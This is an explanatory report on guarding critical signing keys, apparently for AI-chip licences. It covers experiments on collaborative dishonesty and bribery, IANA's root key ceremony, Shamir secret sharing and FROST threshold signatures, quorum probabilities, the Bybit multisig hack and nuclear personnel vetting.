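Maker-checker rules are based on the assumption that a second person makes dishonesty harder. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested whether collaboration could instead encourage it. They recruited 316 students in Germany and put 280 of them into pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number. In the main version, each player earned the reported number in euros, but only if the two reports matched. Each pair played 20 rounds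 and was paid for one chosen at random.

Honest pairs would match in one round out of six. In other versions, the researchers changed what one player earned, and 36 students played both roles alone.

| Version of the game | Average matches in 20 rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 | 17% |
| Both players earn the number rolled | 16.3 | 82% |
| Second player earns €6 for any match | 15.3 | 77% |
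| Second player earns €1 for any match | 12.2 | 61% |
| Second player earns €1 whether or not the numbers match | 8.3 | 42% |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 | 55% |

Pairs with equal pay-offs reported almost 50% more matches than people playing alone. Half of the second players in these pairs claimed a match in all 20 rounds. They included all five whose partner lied just as openly by reporting a six every time, and five of the other 15.

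Changing the first player's pay-offs had almost the same effect as changing the second player's, although only the second player could create a match. The second players apparently cared about what their partners stood to gain.

The version in which the second player earned a fixed €1 is the closest to the situation of a salaried checker. Second players in this version reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have, so some people will evidently help a colleague cheat even when they gain nothing by it. Fixed pay still halved the number of matches compared with equal pay-offs.

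Weisel and Shalvi repeated the equal and fixed-pay versions with 236 students in Britain and got similar results. Doubling the pay-offs made no difference. But the game leaves out much of what a checker does. Neither player could see the other's die, so the second player could neither prove that the first had lied nor report it.

### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora's experiment in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) came closer to the situation of two licensing officers. Its 192 participants, in Munich, played either bribers or officials. A briber could offer up to 60 cents, which the experimenter tripled before passing it on. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour or keep the money without doing so. The favour earned the briber 80 cents, cost the official 20 cents, and took €1.20 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

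In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice won, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe offered |
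|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 16 cents |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 18 cents |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% | 21 cents |

If two officials had each agreed 25% of the time, independently of each other, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases, but the actual rate was around seven times as high. A designer who estimates the risk from a pair by multiplying two small probabilities of corruption could therefore badly underestimate it. Bribers also offered only about 30% more when two officials had to share the bribe.

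Pairs of officials also negotiated better than single officials. Schikora's statistical model predicts that a pair sharing a 15-cent bribe would return the favour 15% of the time, compared with 20% for a single official. For a 50-cent bribe, it predicts 90% for the pair and 72% for the single official. Turning down small bribes and rewarding large ones taught the briber to pay more. This is worrying for a licensing office because a chip smuggler could afford a large bribe.

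The veto failed because officials talked each other out of using it. When they each received the full bribe, they disagreed at first in 32% of transactions, but 73% of those still ended in a corrupt deal. When they split it, they disagreed at first in 39%, and 53% of those ended in a corrupt deal. Of the 132 statements Schikora identified in their messages, more than half were arguments for strategies that would earn more money, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

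A possible remedy is to have the officials vote before any discussion and to treat a split vote as a refusal. Both officials favoured a deal from the start, and went through with it, in 24% of transactions when each received the full bribe and 22% when they shared it. Under this rule, corruption might have stayed close to the rate for one official. If so, even secret voting would have made two officials hardly any safer than one. The estimate is rough, because the officials had already influenced each other in earlier rounds and might have voted differently under another rule.

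Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. Requiring two people to agree on the bribe had no effect when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This doesn't contradict Schikora, because bribers and officials face different choices. The result suggests that a company selling or buying chips might benefit from requiring two signatures on payments to agents, even if a second official at the licensing office adds little.

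### What the pooled results add

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 34 papers, covering 10,923 participants and 21 tasks. On a scale from 0% (the group reported honestly) to 100% (it lied as much as it could), groups averaged about 36%.

Their analysis supports Weisel and Shalvi's account of how dishonesty spreads. In repeated dice games with equal pay-offs, 68% of second players claimed a match every time when the first player always reported a six, compared with 26% when the first player did not. Lying also increased as the games went on.

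Weisel and Shalvi found that giving one partner less to gain reduced lying, whereas Leib and colleagues found no significant effect of unequal pay-offs. Leib and colleagues estimated that unequal pay-offs reduced lying by about 10 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of 22 points to an increase of 2. Their pooled data are therefore compatible with a useful effect, though probably a smaller one than in the original experiment. Weisel and Shalvi also randomly assigned students to the different versions within the same sessions, which gives a cleaner comparison than one across many different tasks.

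The evidence on larger stakes conflicts too. Doubling the pay-offs made no difference in the British experiment. Leib and colleagues found 1.3 percentage points more lying for each extra dollar at stake in games where players decided one after another, but no clear effect in the other kinds of game.

Groups lied less, by about 17 points on average, when their lies hurt someone rather than only taking money from the experiment's budget. But in Schikora's experiment, corruption harmed other participants or a charity, and officials were still more corrupt in pairs, so reminding signers of the consequences may not be enough.

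The studies behind these averages differ greatly. The methodology blog Data Colada criticised an earlier meta-analysis of individual dishonesty, arguing that even experiments in which people privately report a coin flip can be too different to combine. The objection applies at least as strongly to Leib and colleagues' work, which combined dice games, quizzes and a study of restaurant customers who received too much change.

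### From students to signers

The strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to a signing office is that participants in the experiments did not risk prison. Leib and colleagues excluded studies that punished lying. Schikora represented the risk of punishment only by the 20 cents that a favour cost. His honest officials could block a deal but could not report their partner, so a corrupt official lost nothing by trying to persuade them, whereas in a real office the attempt could end a career.

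The participants may also have been more dishonest than experienced signers would be. Their average age was about 26, and older groups lied slightly less, by half a percentage point for each extra year. Lying was also about 27 points lower in field studies than in laboratories. On the other hand, the experimenters assigned roles at random, whereas a recruiter would look for an employee with debts or a grievance.

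The stakes in the experiments were too small for a useful extrapolation. Weisel and Shalvi's students in Germany could make at most €6 from a round of the dice game, and no group in the pooled studies could gain more than $50 by lying. The possible profit from the Taiwanese server order was over a million times as much. Such a sum could tempt people who would not lie for €6, but pursuing it would carry much greater risks.

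A second signer still blocks someone who acts alone, as well as a thief who steals one smart card. The games included neither threat, so the experiments don't show that a signing office should go back to one signer. The results do undermine the assumption that two colleagues who know each other decide independently, particularly if they can discuss a request before either has voted.

### Choosing who signs with whom

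The evidence is strongest for changing partners regularly. Lying increased over repeated rounds, and Shetty's fraud went undetected for years while he stayed in his post, coming to light when he retired. In an experiment published in 2004, Klaus Abbink, whose bribery game Schikora adapted, found that bribery fell when officials and bribers changed partners each round. A signing office should therefore rotate its officers among customers as well as among colleagues.

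Random pairing works best if the system chooses the checker after the maker has submitted the request. Otherwise a corrupt maker can wait for a day when an accomplice is on duty. Suppose two of an office's ten signers are working together. When one submits a false licence, the chance that the system picks the other as checker is one in nine. If the pair need five false licences and the system chooses a checker separately for each, the chance that all five reach the accomplice is about 1 in 59,000. If one checker approves all five as a batch, the chance rises to one in nine.

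The office should not let signers choose their own partners. In an experiment that Leib and colleagues include, Gross and De Dreu tested who tended to follow rules, then paired participants with others like them. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16% on the lying scale and pairs of rule-breakers 41%. If signers arranged their own shifts, friends who break the same rules could easily end up working together.

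Each signer should also vote before seeing the other's decision, and if they disagree, the request should go to someone outside the pair. Signers who need more information can ask for it in writing, so an auditor can read the exchange. This would slow honest decisions somewhat, but it would remove the private conversation in which Schikora's officials gave up their vetoes.

None of these experiments directly tested separate reporting lines. The PNB case suggests why such separation matters, since a junior employee who depends on a manager for promotion can't easily refuse to approve that manager's entries. A manager checking a subordinate's work may also prefer not to know about misconduct. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) call leaders' wilful ignorance of their subordinates' dishonesty a primary case of collaborative corruption, citing Volkswagen's emissions scandal. A checker who reports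 to another department has less reason to give in to pressure or ignore misconduct.

Unequal pay-offs are harder to arrange. A company can pay checkers a fixed salary, with no bonus for sales or licences issued. But it can't control how a briber divides the money, and a briber who knows of Weisel and Shalvi's results would offer both signers the same amount.

Rewards for reporting an approach could make it much harder to find an accomplice. Suppose 10% of colleagues would accept an offer, 10% would report it and 80% would refuse but say nothing. An insider who keeps asking until someone accepts or reports has a 50% chance of success. If a reward persuades half of the silent 80% to report, that chance falls to 10 in 60, or about 17%. These percentages are invented, but a reward can work this way without changing the mind of anyone who would take a bribe.

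A colleague who has already helped once cannot report the scheme without confessing to it. Leib, writing in Scientific American, suggested forgiving people for their part in wrongdoing if they come forward, while responding to even small acts of deceit. She had not tested this advice. For a signing office, forgiveness would be most useful soon after the first bad signature, when the regulator could still refuse to renew the licence. The office would have to limit the offer to the first person who reports, so that each conspirator has reason to fear that the other will report first.

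## The internet's root key ceremony and threshold signatures

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which looks after the central directory of internet names, relies on outsiders to help control its most important private key, whereas a bank's checkers all work for the bank, even if they are chosen at random. IANA's staff can't normally use the key unless at least three people from unrelated organisations come to a guarded building and unlock their smart cards. Threshold signatures instead split the key itself among the signers.

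### What the root key protects

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program called a resolver looks up each name, starting from the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other top-level domain. The DNSSEC security extensions add digital signatures so that resolvers can detect forged answers. Resolvers that check these signatures store the root's public key and accept answers whose chain of signatures traces back to it.

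Two organisations share the signing. IANA, which is run by the non-profit ICANN, holds the key signing key and uses it only to sign a short list of other keys. Verisign, an American company, holds the zone signing keys on that list and uses them to sign the root zone itself. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), nobody who helps control one organisation's key may help control the other's.

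IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each of IANA's signatures on the list to at most 21 days of validity. A regulator could copy this structure by keeping its main key in a safe and using it a few times a year to authorize a short-lived key for signing chip licences. The chips would need a trustworthy way to check whether the short-lived key had expired, which Petrie's design doesn't provide.

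### How the ceremony works

IANA uses the root key at a ceremony about every three months, alternating between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has one safe for the HSMs and a laptop, and another for deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the HSMs. Seven crypto officers, who can't be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, have keys to the boxes. Any three of them can supply enough cards to activate the HSMs.

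1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. The administrator may not go in alone, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024).
2. One safe controller opens the equipment safe, and a different controller opens the safe that contains the deposit boxes.
3. Each officer takes a smart card from their own box, which opens only with the officer's key and a separate guard key.
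4. The officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time. At least three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active.
5. The HSM signs the list of Verisign's keys, which staff must first confirm really came from Verisign.
6. Staff seal the equipment in numbered, tamper-evident bags and lock it away again.

The ceremony takes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold two of the roles. The PIN for every smart card is 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. IANA relies on the locks and the people who must be present to open them, rather than on the PIN, so the resemblance to the eight zeros that Blair described at the missile bases is superficial.

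The ceremony is open to public scrutiny, although Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, describes the participants as a secret group. IANA publishes the script in advance and streams the ceremony live, so a viewer can notice if someone departs from the script. Afterwards, IANA publishes logs, photographs and outside auditors' reports on its *DNSSEC Information* page.

A different group of seven outsiders protects the backups. IANA encrypts each backup of the root key with another key, which it has divided into seven shares. Rebuilding that key takes five shares. The outsiders must prove every year that they still have their shares.

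### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in El Segundo, staff found a faulty lock that kept them out of one of two safes, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). They had been replacing the safes' old locks, and the lock on the second safe failed before they could open it. ICANN's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to Culpeper.

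A locksmith drilled into the safe, which took two days instead of the few hours staff had expected. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) is a first-hand account by one of the officers. The officers had travelled from around the world for a two-day slot, but three, exactly the number needed, were able to stay longer, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February. Internet users didn't notice the delay because IANA creates the signatures well before they come into use.

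Two months later the pandemic kept the officers away altogether. Domain Incite (2020) reported that DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July without a ceremony. IANA considered drilling open the deposit boxes or asking officers to send in their keys. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the smart cards without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system of outside representatives.

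IANA asked for the officers' keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent theirs and that staff stood in for them at the April ceremony. The staff also signed nine months' worth of keys at once, so that IANA would not need another ceremony until 2021. Both decisions were reasonable in an emergency, but they temporarily removed much of the protection, because employees of one organisation held enough officers' keys to meet the quorum and produced so many signatures in a single session.

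A corrupt manager at a licensing office could use an emergency as an excuse for the same changes. The office would do better to agree beforehand on substitutes from outside its own staff. It would also have to store any pre-signed licences where the signers couldn't reach them.

### The key change of October 2026

IANA replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, as planned. The key had been replaced only once before, in 2018, since signing of the root began in 2010. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

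The replacement took a long time even though nobody had stolen the old key. The pandemic delayed it, and IANA then abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the HSMs were nearing the end of their support, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA published the present key in January 2025, 21 months before using it, to give resolvers time to add it to their trusted keys.

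Resolvers that update automatically accept a new root key only if the old key has signed it and it has remained in place for at least 30 days. A thief with the old key would therefore have to keep up a deception for a month, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. The delay works because the owners of resolvers don't want a false key. A similar delay on AI chips wouldn't stop a smuggler, who would want a false key that unlocked the chips and would be willing to wait a month for it.

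### Dividing a secret

IANA's quorum controls access to the root key, but every HSM that can sign for the root contains the whole key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them can recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing. Components like Postbank's, by contrast, become useless if any custodian loses theirs.

For a 2-of-3 scheme Shamir's method uses a straight line. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so that 20 becomes 3. The secret is 5. A dealer picks a random slope, 3, and calculates points on the line 5 + 3x:

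- Share 1 is 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.
- Share 2 is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.
- Share 3 is 5 + 3 × 3 = 14.

The holder of share 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8. All 17 secrets are still possible, because each matches exactly one slope. Two holders can combine their shares to work out the line, and the secret is its value at x = 0.

The holders can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 17. When holders i and j take part, the weight for holder i is j/(j − i), so the weights for holders 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which equals 1 modulo 17. The weights are therefore 27 and −9, which equal 10 and 8 modulo 17. The two shares are 8 and 14, so the holders calculate 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192. Dividing 192 by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret.

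A 3-of-7 scheme replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Each additional share required adds another power of x to the equation. Real schemes use numbers about 77 digits long instead of numbers up to 16.

The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret. They add a line that passes through zero, such as 4x, to the original line, which gives 5 + 7x. The new shares are 12, 2 and 9, and combining shares 1 and 3 gives 10 × 12 + 8 × 9 = 192, which still leaves 5. Someone who stole the old share 1 last year and the new share 3 today would calculate 10 × 8 + 8 × 9 = 152, which leaves 16 instead of 5. A chipmaker whose public key is fixed in hardware can therefore replace a departing holder without changing any chips. The remaining holders must destroy their old shares, because any two old shares still reveal the secret.

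Secret sharing on its own protects a key only until someone uses it. The holders then have to combine their shares on one computer, and anyone who controls that computer at the time can copy the key.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures avoid this danger. FROST, one of the best-known schemes, produces Schnorr signatures, which have unusually simple mathematics. The Internet Research Task Force published a full description of FROST in 2024 as RFC 9591.

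An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key s and a public key Y = gˢ. The number g is fixed and public, and the system is one in which nobody can practically work out s from gˢ. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, used only once, and calculates R = gʳ. Hashing R, Y and m together gives a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + c × s. Anyone can check that gᶻ = R × Yᶜ, which holds because both sides equal gʳ⁺ᶜˢ.

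The formula for z only adds and multiplies, so several people can each calculate a part of it. In FROST they do this in two rounds:

1. Each signer i picks two secret one-time numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends a coordinator g raised to each of them. The coordinator can't work back to the secret numbers.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and everyone's values. Each signer hashes these to get a binding factor, ρᵢ, for each participant, then combines the values into a joint R and calculates the challenge c.
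3. Each signer returns zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ, where sᵢ is the signer's share and λᵢ is the weight from secret sharing.
4. The coordinator adds the responses to get z.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 from the earlier example sign a message, the challenge is 2, and their one-time numbers combine to 4 for holder 1 and 6 for holder 3. Holder 1 returns 4 + 2 × 10 × 8 = 164, which leaves 11 when divided by 17. Holder 3 returns 6 + 2 × 8 × 14 = 230, which leaves 9. These add up to 20, which leaves 3. A single signer with the whole key, 5, and r = 4 + 6 = 10 would also get 10 + 2 × 5 = 20, which leaves 3. The holders have produced the same signature without revealing their shares.

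The binding factors tie each response to one message and one group of signers. Without them, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the responses into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. A signer must also never reuse its one-time numbers, because a few responses made with the same numbers would reveal that signer's share.

A FROST signature looks like any other Schnorr signature, so a chip needs no special features to check it. Under Petrie's scheme, in which several regulators co-sign, the chip would have to store several public keys and check several signatures. A chip whose permanent code accepts only RSA signatures could not use FROST, but cryptographers have also designed threshold schemes for RSA. A large quantum computer could break both Schnorr and RSA signatures, which matters for keys that must last as long as the hardware.

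The security of threshold signing also depends on how the key is created. If one party, called the dealer, generates the key and hands out the shares, the dealer sees the whole key and could keep a copy. The signers can instead generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever holds the whole key, but RFC 9591 doesn't specify how.

### NIST's threshold call

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many of the cryptographic standards that governments and companies follow, is still collecting designs for threshold schemes, so a chipmaker that wants an official American standard for threshold signatures will have to wait. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final rules for submissions in January. One class of submissions covers threshold versions of methods NIST has already specified, and the other covers methods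 it has not.

Teams first present a preview of their plans, then submit a full package for NIST and others to analyse. Each package must include a specification, open-source code and test results, according to a talk summary from the cryptography conference ICMC. In the first round of previews, 23 teams submitted 26 write-ups, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026). The third round ended on 13 October 2026 after 24 talks, according to NIST.

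NIST says it aims to build a body of reference material, so a successful submission will not automatically become a standard. Its own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since August 2022, according to its list of publications. A company can use FROST without waiting for a standard, but it would have to pay experts to check the software, and its government customers may insist on approved methods.

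### How large should the quorum be?

Ceremonies and threshold signatures both depend on the odds that enough signers are corrupt. If each of n signers is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are corrupt is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for every i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The table applies this to seven signers who each have a 1% chance of being corrupt. It also shows how often too few would turn up if each missed 10% of signing sessions.

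| Signers required | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 6.8% | 0.00001% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.20% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0034% | 0.018% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00003% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0000002% | 2.6% |

Under a 3-of-7 rule, corrupt keyholders would be about 2,000 times less likely to be able to produce a signature than if any one of the seven could sign alone, and the rule would rarely delay a signature. Requiring all seven would prevent signing more than half the time.

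IANA makes a similar calculation with a more pessimistic assumption. It claims that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, even if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. Requiring three officers isn't enough to reach that figure, because at 5% the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.38%, or one in 270. The group would also need two safe controllers, an administrator and a witness. With two people available for each of those four roles, the chance of finding a full group falls to about one in three million. With four administrators and four witnesses, it would rise to 1.2 in a million, just over IANA's limit.

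All these figures assume that signers become corrupt independently of one another. Suppose instead that a tenth of each signer's 1% risk comes from a shared cause that corrupts all seven at once, such as an employer who gives in to a government's threats. Each signer's risk is still 1%, but the 3-of-7 rule now fails about 0.1% of the time, 30 times as often as before. Raising the quorum to five barely helps, because the shared cause corrupts all seven. Signers who know each other may also talk each other into a crime, as Schikora's officials did.

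Shared causes also threaten availability. If seven people each miss one session in ten independently, a 3-of-7 quorum should almost never fall short, but in April 2020 the pandemic kept all the officers at home. Choosing signers with different employers in different countries protects better against shared causes of corruption than raising k does, though it makes travel harder.

### Ceremony or cryptography

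The comparison below is between a ceremony like IANA's and a threshold scheme whose signers work from their own offices.

| | Ceremony with the whole key in an HSM | Threshold signature from separate offices |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft | Breaking into one HSM is enough | The thief needs k shares |
| Collusion | At least seven people in four roles | Any k holders |
| Remote coercion | The victim must travel and act in front of witnesses | The victim can sign alone at a desk |
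| Accountability | Video, logs and witnesses show who took part | The signature does not show who took part |
| Cost | Guarded sites, travel and auditors | Several secure devices and expert checks of the software |
| Speed | About four times a year, with 30 days' notice | Seconds, plus the time people take to read the request |

Threshold signatures protect against key theft better than the root key ceremony does. A thief who extracts the key from one of IANA's HSMs can sign with it indefinitely. Stealing a single FROST share doesn't let the thief sign anything, and the holders can make the stolen share useless by changing their own.

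The risk of collusion is harder to judge, but the root key ceremony seems to guard against it better. Three corrupt FROST holders could secretly sign a false licence from three different countries, and the licence wouldn't show which three had signed it. In the ceremony, three corrupt crypto officers would still need the controllers, the administrator and the witness, and they would be on camera. To come close to that protection, a threshold scheme would need chips that accept a licence only with a receipt from an independent log.

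Coercing signers is also easier if they work at home. A gang that took signers' families hostage would still have to coerce k people at once, but none of them would have to act normally for hours in front of strangers and a live audience. Companies could get much of the protection of a witnessed ceremony by keeping each share in an HSM at a different organisation, in a room where two people have to be present.

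A full key ceremony is generally too slow for everyday signing. A chipmaker couldn't issue eight-day chip licences at a quarterly ceremony or wait 30 days to sign an urgent firmware fix, though it could hold its own ceremonies more often. The full ceremony, like the strictest two-person rules, is best kept for creating and backing up the most important keys.

### What Bybit's signers saw

On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer, using keys on separate devices. The hackers didn't steal those keys, and there is no evidence that they bribed or threatened the signers.

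Instead, the hackers attacked the website that the signers used. Bybit's staff prepared transfers through Safe, a widely used service for shared wallets. The hackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of Safe's website so that it behaved differently for Bybit. The signers saw a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the data sent to their devices replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that gave the hackers control. The devices didn't show this change in an easily understood form, and the signers approved it.

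Bybit's wallet checked several separate signatures, but a threshold scheme would have failed in the same way. FROST guarantees that enough holders agreed to sign a particular string of data, but it doesn't guarantee that they understood it. A bigger quorum would not have helped much either, because the signers relied on the same website. If each screen has a 2% chance of showing false information, three signers with independent screens would all be deceived only 0.0008% of the time. When signers share a website, the chance that all of them are deceived stays at 2%, however many there are.

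A ceremony is open to the same attack. IANA's officers and everyone watching the live stream depend on what the laptop in the room displays, so if someone had tampered with it, they would all see the same false screen. IANA limits the damage by using the root key only to sign the list of keys, so an unusual request should stand out. Bybit's wallet, by contrast, let the signers replace its controlling program through the same process as an ordinary transfer.

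A chip licence is easier to check than Bybit's transaction, because a signer's device could display all three fields of Petrie's version. The signers' devices should run software from different suppliers and fetch the approved request from the register instead of from the person who wants the signature. The HSM could refuse to sign anything except a licence with a reasonable allowance. Firmware is too long to show on a screen, so its signers would have to rely on independent rebuilds.

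## Vetting the people who hold critical keys

If each of seven keyholders has a 5% chance of being corrupt instead of 1%, the risk that at least three of them are corrupt rises more than a hundredfold. Vetting is meant to reduce the chance that any one keyholder is corrupt, by checking people before they get access and watching for trouble afterwards. The strictest American programmes cover people who work with nuclear weapons. The rules for nuclear power plants are a closer model for a chipmaker, because private companies run most of the plants and do the vetting themselves.

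### Three nuclear programmes

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers missile crews and others with nuclear weapons duties. The Energy Department, whose contractors build and maintain the weapons, has a similar Human Reliability Program (HRP), set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules for power plants in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*.

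| | Personnel Reliability Program | Human Reliability Program | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Staff with nuclear weapons duties | Staff with access to nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-usable material, and some others who could seriously harm national security | Anyone who may enter protected areas unescorted, anyone who could affect safety or security by computer, security staff, and the officials who review the checks |
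| Checks | Security, medical and psychological | Security clearance, health, psychology, conduct, drugs and alcohol, with a polygraph for some posts | Identity, past jobs, credit, criminal record, references, psychology, drugs and alcohol |
| Frequency | Before certification, then continuous | Four reviews a year apart, random drug and alcohol tests at least yearly, a psychological test every third year | Before access, then continuous observation, with new credit and criminal checks every three or five years |
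| Who can remove someone | The certifying official, usually a commander | A supervisor can remove someone at once, but only a senior federal manager can revoke certification | The plant operator's reviewing official |

The power plant rule covers people who can interfere with a plant electronically, even if they never enter it. Someone who submits signing requests from home has the same kind of access. A plant operator may accept a contractor's checks, but only the operator can grant access. A chipmaker could apply the same rule to outsourced help desks like those that Lapsus$ exploited.

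An applicant for unescorted access first gives written consent. The operator then confirms the applicant's identity and questions past employers. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the operator has to find another source. The operator also examines the applicant's full credit history and criminal record, and speaks to referees who are not close relatives or members of the applicant's household. A psychologist or psychiatrist gives every applicant a standard test and interviews those whose jobs are critical to safety or security. Applicants can correct mistakes in what the operator finds. Operators share refusals with one another, so an applicant can't hide a rejection when applying to another plant.

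Some impostors get through vetting at the identity check. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that teaches security awareness, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, so the check had covered the wrong person. Plant operators also compare fingerprints with the applicant's claimed identity.

Once people have access, they must report their own arrests and any worrying behaviour by colleagues, which they train every year to recognize. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization*, supervisors also learn to spot changes that could mean someone is no longer fit for the job. These duties matter more against bribery than the checks at entry. Fahd's recruits at AT&T and the support agents at Coinbase took bribes after they were hired, so a background check on their first day might have found nothing.

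The rules may become looser. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements, including some on access authorization, with ones based on performance and risk. A regulator of chip signing would also have to choose between these two kinds of rule. An auditor can easily tell whether a company has followed a fixed list of checks, but the plant rule's general objective of "high assurance" that staff are trustworthy leaves much more to the company's judgement.

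### Making it easy to remove someone

The HRP resolves any doubt about a person's eligibility against that person, but it softens the consequences. A supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive work immediately and notify a manager within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution rather than a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself grounds for cutting pay. Only the site's senior federal manager can turn it into a revocation, and the person then gets written reasons and a right to a review.

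Supervisors should be more willing to act on a suspicion when doing so doesn't ruin anybody. The launch officers at Malmstrom had a reason not to report a friend for cheating, since it could have ended his career. Paying suspended signers in full would also give a coerced employee a way out, because they could ask to come off signing duty without telling colleagues why.

The HRP is more careful about accusations that are easy to make and hard to disprove. Two managers must agree that a test is appropriate before someone is tested on suspicion of using drugs or alcohol, and at least one of them must be in the person's chain of supervision or on the programme's medical staff. Without such a safeguard, a corrupt manager could use vetting to get rid of an honest signer who kept refusing bad requests.

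Before nominating an additional post to the programme, managers must also consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make vetting its holder unnecessary, and adopt those controls if feasible. A chipmaker should copy this rule first. If 300 engineers can reach the signing system, removing access for 280 of them would be cheaper and more reliable than examining the finances and alcohol use of all 300.

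Published removal rates are scarce. Defense Department figures from the mid-1970s show that the Personnel Reliability Program removed about 5,000 people a year out of nearly 120,000, or roughly 4%. At that rate, an office with 25 signers would lose about one a year and would need a trained replacement ready. Drug use was a common reason for removal, so the figure is a poor measure of how many disloyal people the programme found. A low rate would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the staff were reliable or that supervisors were ignoring problems.

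Vetting also depends on accurate records. John Walker, the Navy spy, reportedly avoided a new background investigation by forging an entry in his own file. The power plant rule addresses part of this problem by requiring that the people who do the vetting be vetted too. A signing office would also need to keep personnel files where neither signers nor anyone who might want to protect them could change the entries.

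### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The HRP can require one as part of a counterintelligence evaluation, but the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains that this evaluation now applies only to designated posts. A 2003 report by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, showed why even a fairly accurate polygraph works badly when almost everyone tested is innocent.

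The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. The examiner decides how suspicious a result must be before the employee fails, and can set the bar to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the innocent:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | about 1,600 | about 40 |
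| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

With the first setting, an employee who fails has about a one in 200 chance of being a spy. One investigator spending a week on each of the roughly 1,600 people who failed would need more than 30 years, and the two spies who passed would still be in their jobs. The second setting makes the investigation manageable but lets eight of the ten spies pass.

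In general, the share of employees failing the test who are spies is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all employees who are spies, d is the chance that a spy fails and f is the chance that an innocent person fails. Here p is 0.1%, d is 80% and f is 16%. Because p is so small, false alarms far outnumber correct ones unless f is small too. Repeating the test may not help much, since an innocent person who sweats under questioning the first time will probably do so again.

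The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Defenders of polygraphs reply that people often confess during the test, or don't apply because they know they will have to take it. Both effects are plausible, and the table leaves them out. But confidence in the test can also do harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow. His spending was a much better clue, since he had bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary.

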